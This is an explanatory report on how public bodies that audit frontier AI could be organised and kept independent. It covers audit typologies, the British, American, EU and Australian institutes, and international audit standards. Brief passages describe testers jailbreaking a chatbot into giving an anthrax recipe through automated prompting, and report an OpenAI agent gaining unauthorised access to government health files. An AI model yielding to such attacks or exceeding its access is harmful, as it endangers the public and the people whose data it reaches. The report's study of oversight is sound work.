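# Organisational forms for public bodies that audit frontier AI systems

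## What is a public audit body, and what would it audit at an AI company?

A public audit body is an organisation that a state sets up to audit others or to supervise their auditors, and that answers to a public authority. Familiar examples audit government finances, such as the auditor general's offices in Britain and Ireland and the court of accounts in France. Governments are now considering whether a similar body should check the safety claims of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes the options: the state can audit advanced AI itself, support a market of private auditors, or do both.

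The case for outside checks is that AI companies keep many details of how they build, test and guard their models confidential, often for good reason, and most readers could not interpret them anyway. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. They propose relying mainly on private auditors, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval.

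### Frontier AI, evaluation and audit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus the software around it, such as filters on what users may ask and tools the model may operate. Brundage and colleagues count a model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. An unchanged model can therefore drop out of an auditor's remit as competing models improve.

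An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is an outside examination of claims or conduct against a stated standard, ending in a reported finding. If a model completes 12 of 40 hacking exercises in an evaluation, that result alone does not breach any standard. But if the company has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes more than ten, an auditor can check whether those safeguards exist. Audits draw evidence from evaluations, documents, interviews and logs.

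An outside auditor is not always independent of the company. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual labels for audits. A company performs a first-party audit on its own products. A customer or other contractual partner, or someone it hires, performs a second-party audit. An "ostensibly" independent party performs a third-party audit, but a consultant whom the company picks and pays may still carry that label.

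INTOSAI's *ISSAI 100*, a basic standard from the international organisation of government auditors, names three parties to every audit: the auditor, the responsible party and the intended users. At an AI company the responsible party is the developer, and the intended users might be regulators, customers, insurers or the public. A good deal of outside work on AI is meant for a different audience, so it may not amount to an audit even if it is excellent. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for one of them, Goodfire, is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

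### Four different jobs

Suppose a rule says that a frontier model must not help a novice break into a hospital's network. Setting the standard means deciding what counts as help and how much is too much. Testing means measuring how much help the model gives. Auditing means checking whether the company's claim to meet the standard is true, including whether the company ran its own tests as it described. Enforcement requires the power to fine the company, sue it or stop the release if the claim is false.

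One agency can do several of these jobs. The US road safety regulator crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the jobs. It describes independent verification organisations, private assessors that government licenses or designates to judge AI developers' safety measures. These assessors would produce "evidence, not verdicts". Legislators and standards bodies would write the criteria, and regulators and courts would decide the consequences of a finding.

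A voluntary safety accord that six large technology companies have signed with the White House shows what happens when one of the jobs is missing. The companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards, which are the companies' own.

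Enforcement is the other common gap. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). California used one such tool, which no evaluator could have used, in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called a loss of control of the company's AI agents.

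### What there is to examine

Stein and colleagues divide AI audits by their object: a company's governance, its security, and the model.

Governance covers who decides what, and on what information. If a company's policy gives its safety team a veto over releases, an auditor can read the decision records and interview the staff involved to find out whether the veto works in practice.

Security covers how the company protects its systems and secrets, above all the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that let whoever holds them run the model. A company may protect its public product well but store its weights insecurely. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the product's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

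An audit of the model itself covers its behaviour. For example, an auditor might rerun a sample of the company's own tests to check the published figure for how often the model refuses to write malware.

Other authors use different categories for what is audited. *Auditing large language models* (2023) distinguishes between governance, the model and its applications. Brundage and colleagues treat computing hardware as a separate category, partly because a company's hardware use would reveal a large training run it had not announced.

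A more serious disagreement concerns what an audit finding should cover. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole. They argue that an audit can be right about the flagship product and still mislead if the company is running a riskier model internally with fewer restrictions. Kalkar and colleagues want a finding to cover only a specific version in a specific use, and never a developer or a brand in general. Both have a point, and the right scope depends partly on what is being audited. A test result applies to the version tested and may be out of date after the next update, whereas a finding about whether the safety team has a working veto applies to the company.

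### Supreme audit institutions and their three forms

A supreme audit institution is a country's highest auditor of its government's spending and performance. These institutions have long audited powerful organisations that often do not want scrutiny, and they come in three forms. The table draws on *Overview of Supreme Audit Institution (SAI) Models*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), and *Characteristics of Different External Audit Systems* (2004), from DFID, Britain's former development ministry.

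| Form | Who decides | Who receives the report | What powers follow | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head (Westminster or parliamentary) | One office-holder, often called the auditor general | A parliamentary committee, and the public | The committee makes recommendations to government; the office can pass findings to legal authorities; some offices can now impose fines | United Kingdom, Ireland, Denmark, Chile |
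| Board (collegiate) | Several members jointly | Parliament | Generally no power to punish | Germany, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea |
| Court (judicial or Napoleonic) | The members of the court | The court itself rules on liability; its links with parliament are often limited | Rulings against officials, including fines and orders to repay | France, Turkey, Brazil |

The categories overlap. UNODC adds an unofficial "mixed model" for countries that borrow from several forms. Miller's *Overview of the different models of SAIs* counts some fifty countries whose auditor is also a judge, and notes that South Africa, Thailand and Latvia have recently given single-head offices the power to sanction misuse of public money. According to DFID, single-head offices and boards differ mainly in their internal structure and fit into much the same system of parliamentary accountability.

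The typology combines the choice of how many people must agree on a finding with the choice of whether a finding has legal force. A government designing a new body can make these choices separately.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Supreme audit institutions audit governments. CAG of India's *Chapter II General Standards* describes a setting in which public entities use taxes and other public resources and are accountable to the people who provide them. The danger is that a minister may want a report softened, delayed or never written. Safeguards against this include having parliament appoint board members for fixed terms and having the auditor report to parliament instead of to the ministry that spent the money.

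None of this was designed for private companies. An AI developer can influence its auditor in ways that a finance ministry seldom can. The developer holds the model and nearly all the information about it, and may also choose and pay the auditor. It is also an obvious future employer for the auditor's staff, which is why Brundage and colleagues ask for cooling-off periods between jobs in industry and audit.

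Ministers may also want to influence an audit body's findings, whether to help a national AI industry grow or to control the news. The US centre that assesses AI models belongs to the Commerce Department. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports, citing two former officials, that the administration recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had already stopped publishing its research, and critics fear that it could now tone down its findings in deference to the industry. An AI audit body therefore has to be independent of both ministers and companies, but protecting it from one can expose it to the other. Industry fees make it less reliant on the government's budget, but they come from the companies it audits. Government backing can help it force companies to open their records, and it also gives ministers influence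 over the body.

The work also differs from government audit, much of which looks back at money already spent, though some audit courts also check transactions in advance. An AI audit is often most useful before a release, when time is short. The standards are also less settled than those of accounting. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. For the technical work, aviation or nuclear safety is probably a closer model than the audit of public accounts. Government audit institutions are more useful on the narrower question of how to protect a body whose findings are unwelcome to the people in power.

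### Independence, capture and credibility

Independence is the freedom to choose what to audit, reach findings and publish them without permission from the audited organisation or ministers. A public body is captured when its judgement shifts towards the interests of those it is meant to check. A finding is credible to the extent that outsiders have good reason to believe it. These qualities are distinct, and an independent body can easily be captured or produce findings that lack credibility.

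Even if a statute bars companies from giving an audit body orders, the body can still be captured through social and professional ties, without any bribery. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between today's AI evaluators and the staff of frontier companies, who share professional networks and ideas about which risks matter.

An audit body can also miss serious problems without being captured. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, regularly tested facial recognition products, but Raji and colleagues recount that before 2019 it failed to measure differences between demographic groups. For years it therefore missed that the risk of a false identification could be as much as 100 times higher for Asian and African American people than for white men. Raji and colleagues attribute this to limited audit capacity,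 not to pressure from vendors.

An auditor's access matters as much as its honesty. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. The lowest takes a few weeks or months and relies heavily on what the company provides, so even an honest auditor at that level could easily miss deliberate deception. Only the highest level would rule out deception, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

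An audit body is credible when outsiders have good reason to believe its findings, whether or not they do. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors trusted top ratings from government-designated credit rating agencies but had poor grounds to, because the banks selling the securities chose and paid the agencies. By contrast, even a laboratory controlled by a minister could give outsiders good reason to believe a result by publishing a test that anyone can repeat. Auditors of frontier AI often cannot do this, because a full account of how a model helps an attacker would itself help attackers. Readers then have to rely more on who did the work and under what protections.

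### A disputed release

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and objected that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government later lifted the order, and the company began to restore access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to the Russian technology site The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*. For nearly three weeks, outsiders had little evidence for judging whether the government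 or Anthropic was right.

Now suppose that the government sides with the company. The company plans to release a new frontier model in two weeks. Auditors from a public audit body test a pre-release version and find that it gives serious help with cyberattacks, since people of modest skill can use it to break into test networks that they can't break into without it. The company disputes the test, saying that the auditors used a version without the final filters, that the test networks were easier to break into than real ones, and that rival models already give as much help. The auditors answer that the filters arrived too late to test and that users have got around similar filters before. The minister responsible for technology wants the release to go ahead, because a foreign competitor is about to launch and the company has promised a large investment at home.

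Everyone involved may be acting in good faith, and the auditors may be wrong. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a procedure for such disputes: the company responds, a separate panel of evaluators re-examines the contested finding, and any remaining disagreement stays visible in the record. This takes time, and there are only fourteen days. Somebody has to decide whether the finding stands. In an audit office with a single head, the head decides alone; on a board, the members have to agree or vote; and a court would have to hear the company's defence before ruling.

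## Which public bodies assess frontier AI today, and to whom do they answer?

As of December 2026, four public bodies come closest to auditing frontier AI: Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), America's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the European Union's AI Office and the Australian AI Safety Institute. CAISSI, which tests models for the US Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn. All four bodies belong to the executive branch. Only the EU office has the legal power to demand access to a model, and the others depend on developers' consent.

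The table's British and American budget figures come from *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, and *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV. The dismissal entries follow from each body's place in its government. No statute protects any of the four heads, so ordinary staffing rules apply.

| | UK: AISI | US: CAISSI | EU: AI Office | Australia: AI Safety Institute |
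|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision of 2023; no statute | Directives from the commerce secretary; no statute of its own | Commission decision of 2024; powers under the EU AI Act | Government decision under the National AI Plan; no statute |
| Head | Henry de Zoete, director | Arvind Raman, named acting director in August 2026 | A senior Commission official | Kate Conroy, general manager |
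| Who can dismiss the head | The department, under civil service rules | The commerce secretary | The Commission, under EU staff rules | The department's secretary, under public service rules |
| Department above it | Science ministry (at its founding, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology) | Commerce Department, through the standards agency NIST | European Commission, digital policy department | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
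| Budget | About £66 million a year | About $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget | A$29.9 million pledged at its launch |
| Source of access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power since 2 August 2026 | Voluntary; the government plans a legal duty |
| What it may publish | Publishes research, within confidentiality agreements | No guaranteed right; has reportedly stopped publishing research | May publish, subject to trade secrets; the Commission must list the riskiest models | Shares information on risks; no guaranteed right |
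| Duty to report to a legislature | None of its own | None of its own | The Commission must report on the office to the European Parliament by August 2028 | None of its own |
| Nearest audit form | Single head, in outline only | Single head, in outline only | None; a regulator with an expert panel | Single head, in outline only |

The British, American and Australian bodies only slightly resemble an audit office under a single head. An auditor general typically holds a post protected by statute and reports to parliament. The heads of these bodies are officials who ultimately answer to a minister or, in the American case, the president.

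### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government created AISI in 2023, and it is by far the best-funded testing institute. According to a column in Mint, it has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join.

Much of the institute's work is attacking models to test their safeguards. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile carried by The Indian Express, describes four experts trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It passes its results to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

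AISI's work is more evaluation than audit. It can measure how long a safeguard lasts under attack (about six hours, for one new version of ChatGPT), but it has no legal standard to hold the developer to. It also has no right to read the company's records to check whether the company did what it promised.

AISI does publish its findings, sometimes quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026, and the institute published its findings six days later. That record gives outsiders some reason to trust it. But staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and the law gives the institute no right to publish if a minister or developer objects. Its director has written to a Commons committee about the institute's access to models, but he is not required to report regularly to parliament.

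### The American centre and Executive Order 14409

The American centre, CAISI, also gets its models by agreement. In 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones to reflect directives from the commerce secretary. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the model itself can do. Staff from other agencies can take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which suits national security work but makes the results harder to publish.

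Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, added a voluntary review in which developers can submit new frontier models to the government for security testing before release. The centre does part of this testing. The order rests on national security grounds. Because the review is voluntary, officials had to persuade companies to take part. According to ITPro's *Reports*, leaders of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were due at the White House on 4 August to discuss new safeguards, which were also expected to be voluntary.

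The review may be voluntary in law, but a company deciding whether to take part also has to consider that it depends on the goodwill of a government that can stop its sales abroad. The US government did this in June with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The centre has little protection from the politicians above it. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in the summer after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that Raman, Fall's temporary replacement, already ran the Commerce office that oversees the centre. He therefore held both posts.

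The White House may be taking closer control of the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report of 12 October by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. An unnamed Commerce official said the commerce secretary had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If these accounts are right, the people who make policy on frontier AI also manage the tests that are supposed to inform it. The accounts fit the earlier Associated Press report that staff had begun answering informally to a White House office, though that report also relied on unnamed people.

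### The EU's power to evaluate models

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. These rules took effect for developers in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU AI Act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

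The office would normally begin an inquiry by asking for documents. If these don't show whether the developer has complied, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. For either kind of evaluation, the Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

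An evaluation can lead to orders and fines, which an AISI test cannot. If it raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

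A scientific panel of independent experts advises the EU's AI Office. The European Commission selects the members, who must be independent of AI developers, publicly declare their interests and take no instructions from anyone in their panel work. The panel can issue a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. An alert can lead to an evaluation of the model, which the Commission can appoint panel members to carry out.

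The panel is the closest any of the four systems comes to an audit board, because its outside experts can raise concerns that officials would rather ignore. But it lacks an audit board's authority. The Commission chooses its members, decides whether to act on an alert and determines what follows from an evaluation. The AI Office is also tasked with encouraging the development and use of AI in Europe, which gives it reasons to avoid conflict with a large developer. By December 2026 the Office had held its powers for only four months, too short a time to show how it will use them when a large company resists.

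### New models withheld from British testers

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to selected organisations in the United States. AISI, which in April had been the only government body outside the country with access to the original Mythos, did not get access to the new model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded AISI from pre-release testing.

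De Zoete acknowledged the loss in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee. He wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad; Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* quotes the announcement in Greek.

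On 24 September the news outlet Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs.

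The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". This claim is hard to assess from outside. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, which is consistent with such a policy only if the Americans had finished their review first.

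A British official, also unnamed, then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. The British government neither confirmed nor denied that there had been a request. It said AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

The reported end of the episode is no better documented. On 11 October the Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the claim from Reuters, which had received no immediate reply from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. The same month Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said publicly that the institute was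 evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

So the evidence is uneven:

- **On the record:** AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 when it launched, and in October it was testing new models, one of them Google's Gemini 4 Argon.
- **From unnamed sources:** the White House made the request, and the National Cyber Director's office sent it. Three people, one of them British, support the first claim.
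- **From the Telegraph's report:** the administration withdrew the request.

Narayan's statement is limited evidence of the reversal, because Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express notes that he did not name every model under test and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. It is also unproven that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, although its conduct fits that explanation.

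Even the confirmed part is awkward for Britain, because AISI could not get a copy of a model it wanted to test despite its large budget, skilled staff and good reputation. Narayan said that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A British statute would solve only part of this. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that condition would not apply to a model offered only to American organisations. The EU's powers are similarly limited, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply only to those placed on the EU market. If the US government told an American developer to withhold a model already on sale in Europe, the developer would have to choose between an EU fine and a dispute with its own government.

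### "Guardrails for Growth"

In November 2026 the committee that Byrne chairs, now the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for Growth*, which calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, summarises the evidence behind it. Developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds, and each company judges whether its own models meet them. Former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discourage staff from speaking up.

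The committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards. Several concern the basic conditions for an audit: nobody has defined the unacceptable harms, no statute gives a right of access to models, and no one independently verifies developers' claims. Others, such as the lack of any power to halt unsafe development and weak protection for whistleblowers, concern what happens after an audit.

Its main institutional proposal is a new regulator, separate from AISI. Ministers, who answer to parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence. The regulator would enforce those limits, with powers to require independent verification of a developer's claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. These powers would cover models still in development, which matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened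 during training or testing, before release.

There is a good case for keeping AISI out of enforcement. Its testers depend on developers to explain how a model works and to hand over versions without safeguards, and companies will probably be less forthcoming with a body that can fine them. The institute also spends much of its time helping developers fix the problems it finds, so it would be in an odd position if it later had to rule on whether the fixes were good enough.

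But a separate regulator does not make the testers independent, because AISI would still belong to a department under the same ministers who set the limits. Ministers who wanted a lenient result could shape the regulator's evidence without pressuring the regulator, for instance by changing the institute's priorities or cutting its funding. The regulator would need another source of evidence. The committee's proposed power to require independent verification could provide one, if the verifiers have real access.

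The government had not adopted this plan by the end of November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November, where he proposed that independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage risk and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. His main project was an international agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that AISI is to publish proposed international technical standards for those talks. If governments adopt them, AISI will test models against standards it wrote.

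### Australia's institute and its planned regulator

The Australian AI Safety Institute is the newest of the four. Its task is to evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks (Ayres and Charlton, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). The institute also lists supporting other regulators among its goals. It is part of the industry department and not an independent regulator (ABC News, 2026).

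The job advertisement, Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *General Manager AI Safety Institute*, places the head of Australia's AI Safety Institute in Band 1 of the Senior Executive Service, the lowest of three bands, which gives some idea of the institute's standing. Conroy, a philosopher by training, took up the post in May 2026 and, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute*, kept her role leading work on responsible AI for the Royal Australian Air Force. Several layers of management separate an official at that grade from the minister, and managers at each layer could delay or soften a finding.

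In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files through a government health data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. The incident pushed the government to go further. A joint committee on AI, which Parliament had set up in August, sent the prime minister early advice on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

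The advice caused a small dispute. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports an accusation that the government had vetted the committee's letter, and one senator's worry about interference. The committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair both signed the letter, so it had support from both main parties. Still, the complaint is familiar in public audit, where a draft can lose credibility if ministers see it first, even if they change nothing.

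On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate for mandatory protections and create a "targeted regulator" to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six duties for frontier AI companies:

- keep security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
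- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fall short. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes an Office of AI in the prime minister's department that coordinates the design of the standards. Australia would therefore keep standards, testing and enforcement in separate offices, though two of the three would sit inside ordinary departments. The government has not yet settled how it will define "frontier AI company", what evaluators may see or how large the penalties will be.

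The government announced the plan alongside 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the OpenAI incident, and it accepted all of them. It did not release the full review, and the prime minister suggested that national security was the reason. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the evidence behind the recommendations.

The parliamentary committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, followed later in November with 46 recommendations and more detail on how the checks might work. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that evaluators would work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. This would go well beyond testing a finished model, because evaluators could see whether staff follow the company's safety policy day to day.

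The committee also proposes a "limited-use" rule, under which regulators could not base a penalty on information that a company had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. They could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on other evidence. The rule is meant to get companies to report incidents early. It would also give the separation of testing from enforcement some practical effect, because separating the offices does little for a company if everything it tells one goes straight to the other. But a company could report something damaging mainly to keep it from being used in a penalty case, so the wording of the exception for independent investigation will matter a great deal.

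The committee suggests that companies that train their models abroad, which currently include the leading American developers, meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. This would spare companies from repeating the same tests in each country, but it would also make Australian findings depend on foreign bodies. These include the American centre, which is weakly protected from White House pressure, and AISI, which could not get access to Mythos 5.1.

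The committee also asks for more money for the AI Safety Institute and for a standing parliamentary committee on AI. The standing committee would give the institute and the regulator a body outside government to report to regularly, somewhat as a public accounts committee does for an auditor general, provided that the law requires them to appear before it and lets them speak freely.

None of this is law yet. The Australian government had aimed to introduce its bill by the end of 2026, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, but Information Age now expects only further details by then and the bill in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people able to test the models.

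## What makes an audit body independent in law and in practice?

No statute protects the heads of the four public bodies that assess frontier AI, and three of those bodies depend on developers' consent for access to models. INTOSAI, the international organisation of government auditors, has set out what protection an auditor needs. Its Lima Declaration of 1977 affirmed that auditors must be free from outside influence, and its Mexico Declaration of 2007 turned that idea into eight principles specific enough that compliance can be measured. Both declarations are professional standards, so they bind a government only if its own law adopts them.

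OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) assesses government auditors against the Mexico principles and finds that many lack in practice the independence the law grants them. The OECD's members are mostly rich democracies, and its co-author, the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), supports government auditors around the world.

### The eight principles applied to AI

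INTOSAI wrote its principles for auditors of government. An AI audit body would need most of them to be independent of both ministers and the companies it audits.

Principle 1 calls for a legal framework that is effective in practice as well as in law. For an AI audit body, this means an act of the legislature that creates the body, lists its powers and bars ministers from directing its findings. Britain's AISI and the American centre, CAISI, have no such act, so a later government could merge, redirect or close either without the legislature's approval. The act must also be compatible with other laws. OECD/IDI heard of auditors whose constitutional right to follow public money conflicted with later laws on national security, personal data or state-owned companies. Trade secret law and security classification could limit an AI auditor's powers in the same way.

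The head of the body, or every member if it has a board, needs security of tenure and legal immunity for carrying out normal duties (Principle 2). New Zealand appoints its Auditor-General for a non-renewable seven-year term, with protections modelled on those of senior judges. An AI audit body could copy these terms. Immunity would probably matter more to it than to a government auditor, because a critical report could delay a very profitable release and give the developer a motive to sue whoever signed the report.

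A public auditor also needs a broad mandate and full discretion over how to use it (Principle 3). An AI audit body would need to be free to choose which developers and models to examine, including models that a company uses only internally. It could still take requests. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, accepts written requests from members and committees under published rules and prioritizes those from committee leaders. OECD/IDI recommends that auditors keep the right to postpone or decline such requests.

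A mandate can also be too broad. OECD's *How other actors shape the independence of supreme audit institutions*, a chapter of the same report, describes governments that expect auditors to make up for weak internal controls that they may later have to audit. AISI would face the same conflict if it became an audit body and kept helping developers fix their safeguards.

Unrestricted access to information (Principle 4) would probably be the hardest condition for an AI audit body to meet. The body would need access to models before their release, versions without safeguards, internal test results, decision records and staff for interviews. Unlike a ministry, a developer can put a model beyond the auditor's reach by keeping it out of the country, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1. Even a strong right of access needs some limit on copying, because each extra copy of a model's weights increases the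 risk of theft. Auditors could inspect the weights on the company's premises instead.

Auditors have both a right and an obligation to report on their work (Principle 5). The obligation is probably more useful, because a minister or a company can persuade an auditor not to use a right. If the law requires a report on every completed audit, the head of the body can cite that requirement to anyone who asks them not to report.

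Principle 6 gives auditors the freedom to decide the content and timing of their reports and to publish them. Before an AI audit report is published, somebody has to remove the details that would help an attacker. A developer or minister with that power could also remove embarrassing facts, so the audit body should decide what to withhold, after hearing from both. The published version should state that it is incomplete.

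In Canada, the Speaker of the House of Commons must present the Auditor General's reports to the House as soon as they arrive, or within 15 sitting days if the House is not in session. An AI audit body would need a shorter deadline, because a warning that arrives a month after a release is too late for many of the people who needed it.

Recommendations also need effective follow-up (Principle 7). Georgia's audit office runs an online system, which parliament can access, where public bodies file action plans and evidence of progress. Colombian law requires public bodies to respond to audit findings with an improvement plan, which the auditor monitors. AI developers could file similar plans, but a company may have replaced the model by the time a fix is due. The audit body would then have to check whether the fix also works in the new model.

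Principle 8 covers financial and administrative autonomy, and adequate money and staff. The Auditor-General of South Africa sets its own job requirements and makes its own hiring decisions, outside the general rules for public servants. An AI audit body would need similar freedom over pay, since it would compete for engineers with the companies it audits. It would also need a large budget for computing power, which it might otherwise have to borrow from those companies.

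### How independence wears away

IDI surveys government auditors every three years. Its 2023 survey covered 166 audit institutions, and OECD/IDI summarises the results. The table compares some of these results with those of earlier surveys.

| Measure | Earlier survey | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions with full access to information | 70% (2017) | 44% or 46%; the report gives both figures |
| Average publication rate for reports | 77% (2020) | 69% |
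| Score for legal framework, out of 100 | 68 (2020) | 66 |
| Institutions that can appeal against interference to a supreme court or equivalent | 39% (2020) | 43% |

Among institutions that answered in both 2020 and 2023, the average independence score fell by only one point, to 73 out of 100, despite the apparently dramatic fall in access. The survey also relies on auditors' descriptions of their own treatment, and they have an interest in asking for more freedom and money. It is probably better evidence of where auditors face pressure than of how fast that pressure is growing.

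Much of the interference with audit institutions concerns their budgets. About 74% of the institutions must submit their budget through the finance ministry, which they also audit, and only 20% send it directly to the legislature. Interference in the budget process, such as cuts and late payments, affects 44%. By comparison, 15% report severe interference in their choice of audits, and 10% of heads report undue interference in their work. Auditors often lack full control over their own staff too. Only 22 of 118 countries fully met the criteria for this in a 2021 World Bank index.

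A minister who wants less scrutiny rarely has to forbid an audit, because leaving the auditor's posts vacant or releasing its funds late can have the same effect and is easier to defend in public. An AI audit body would be especially exposed to this, because a government could approve its staff but not its computing budget and still truthfully say that it had never interfered with a test.

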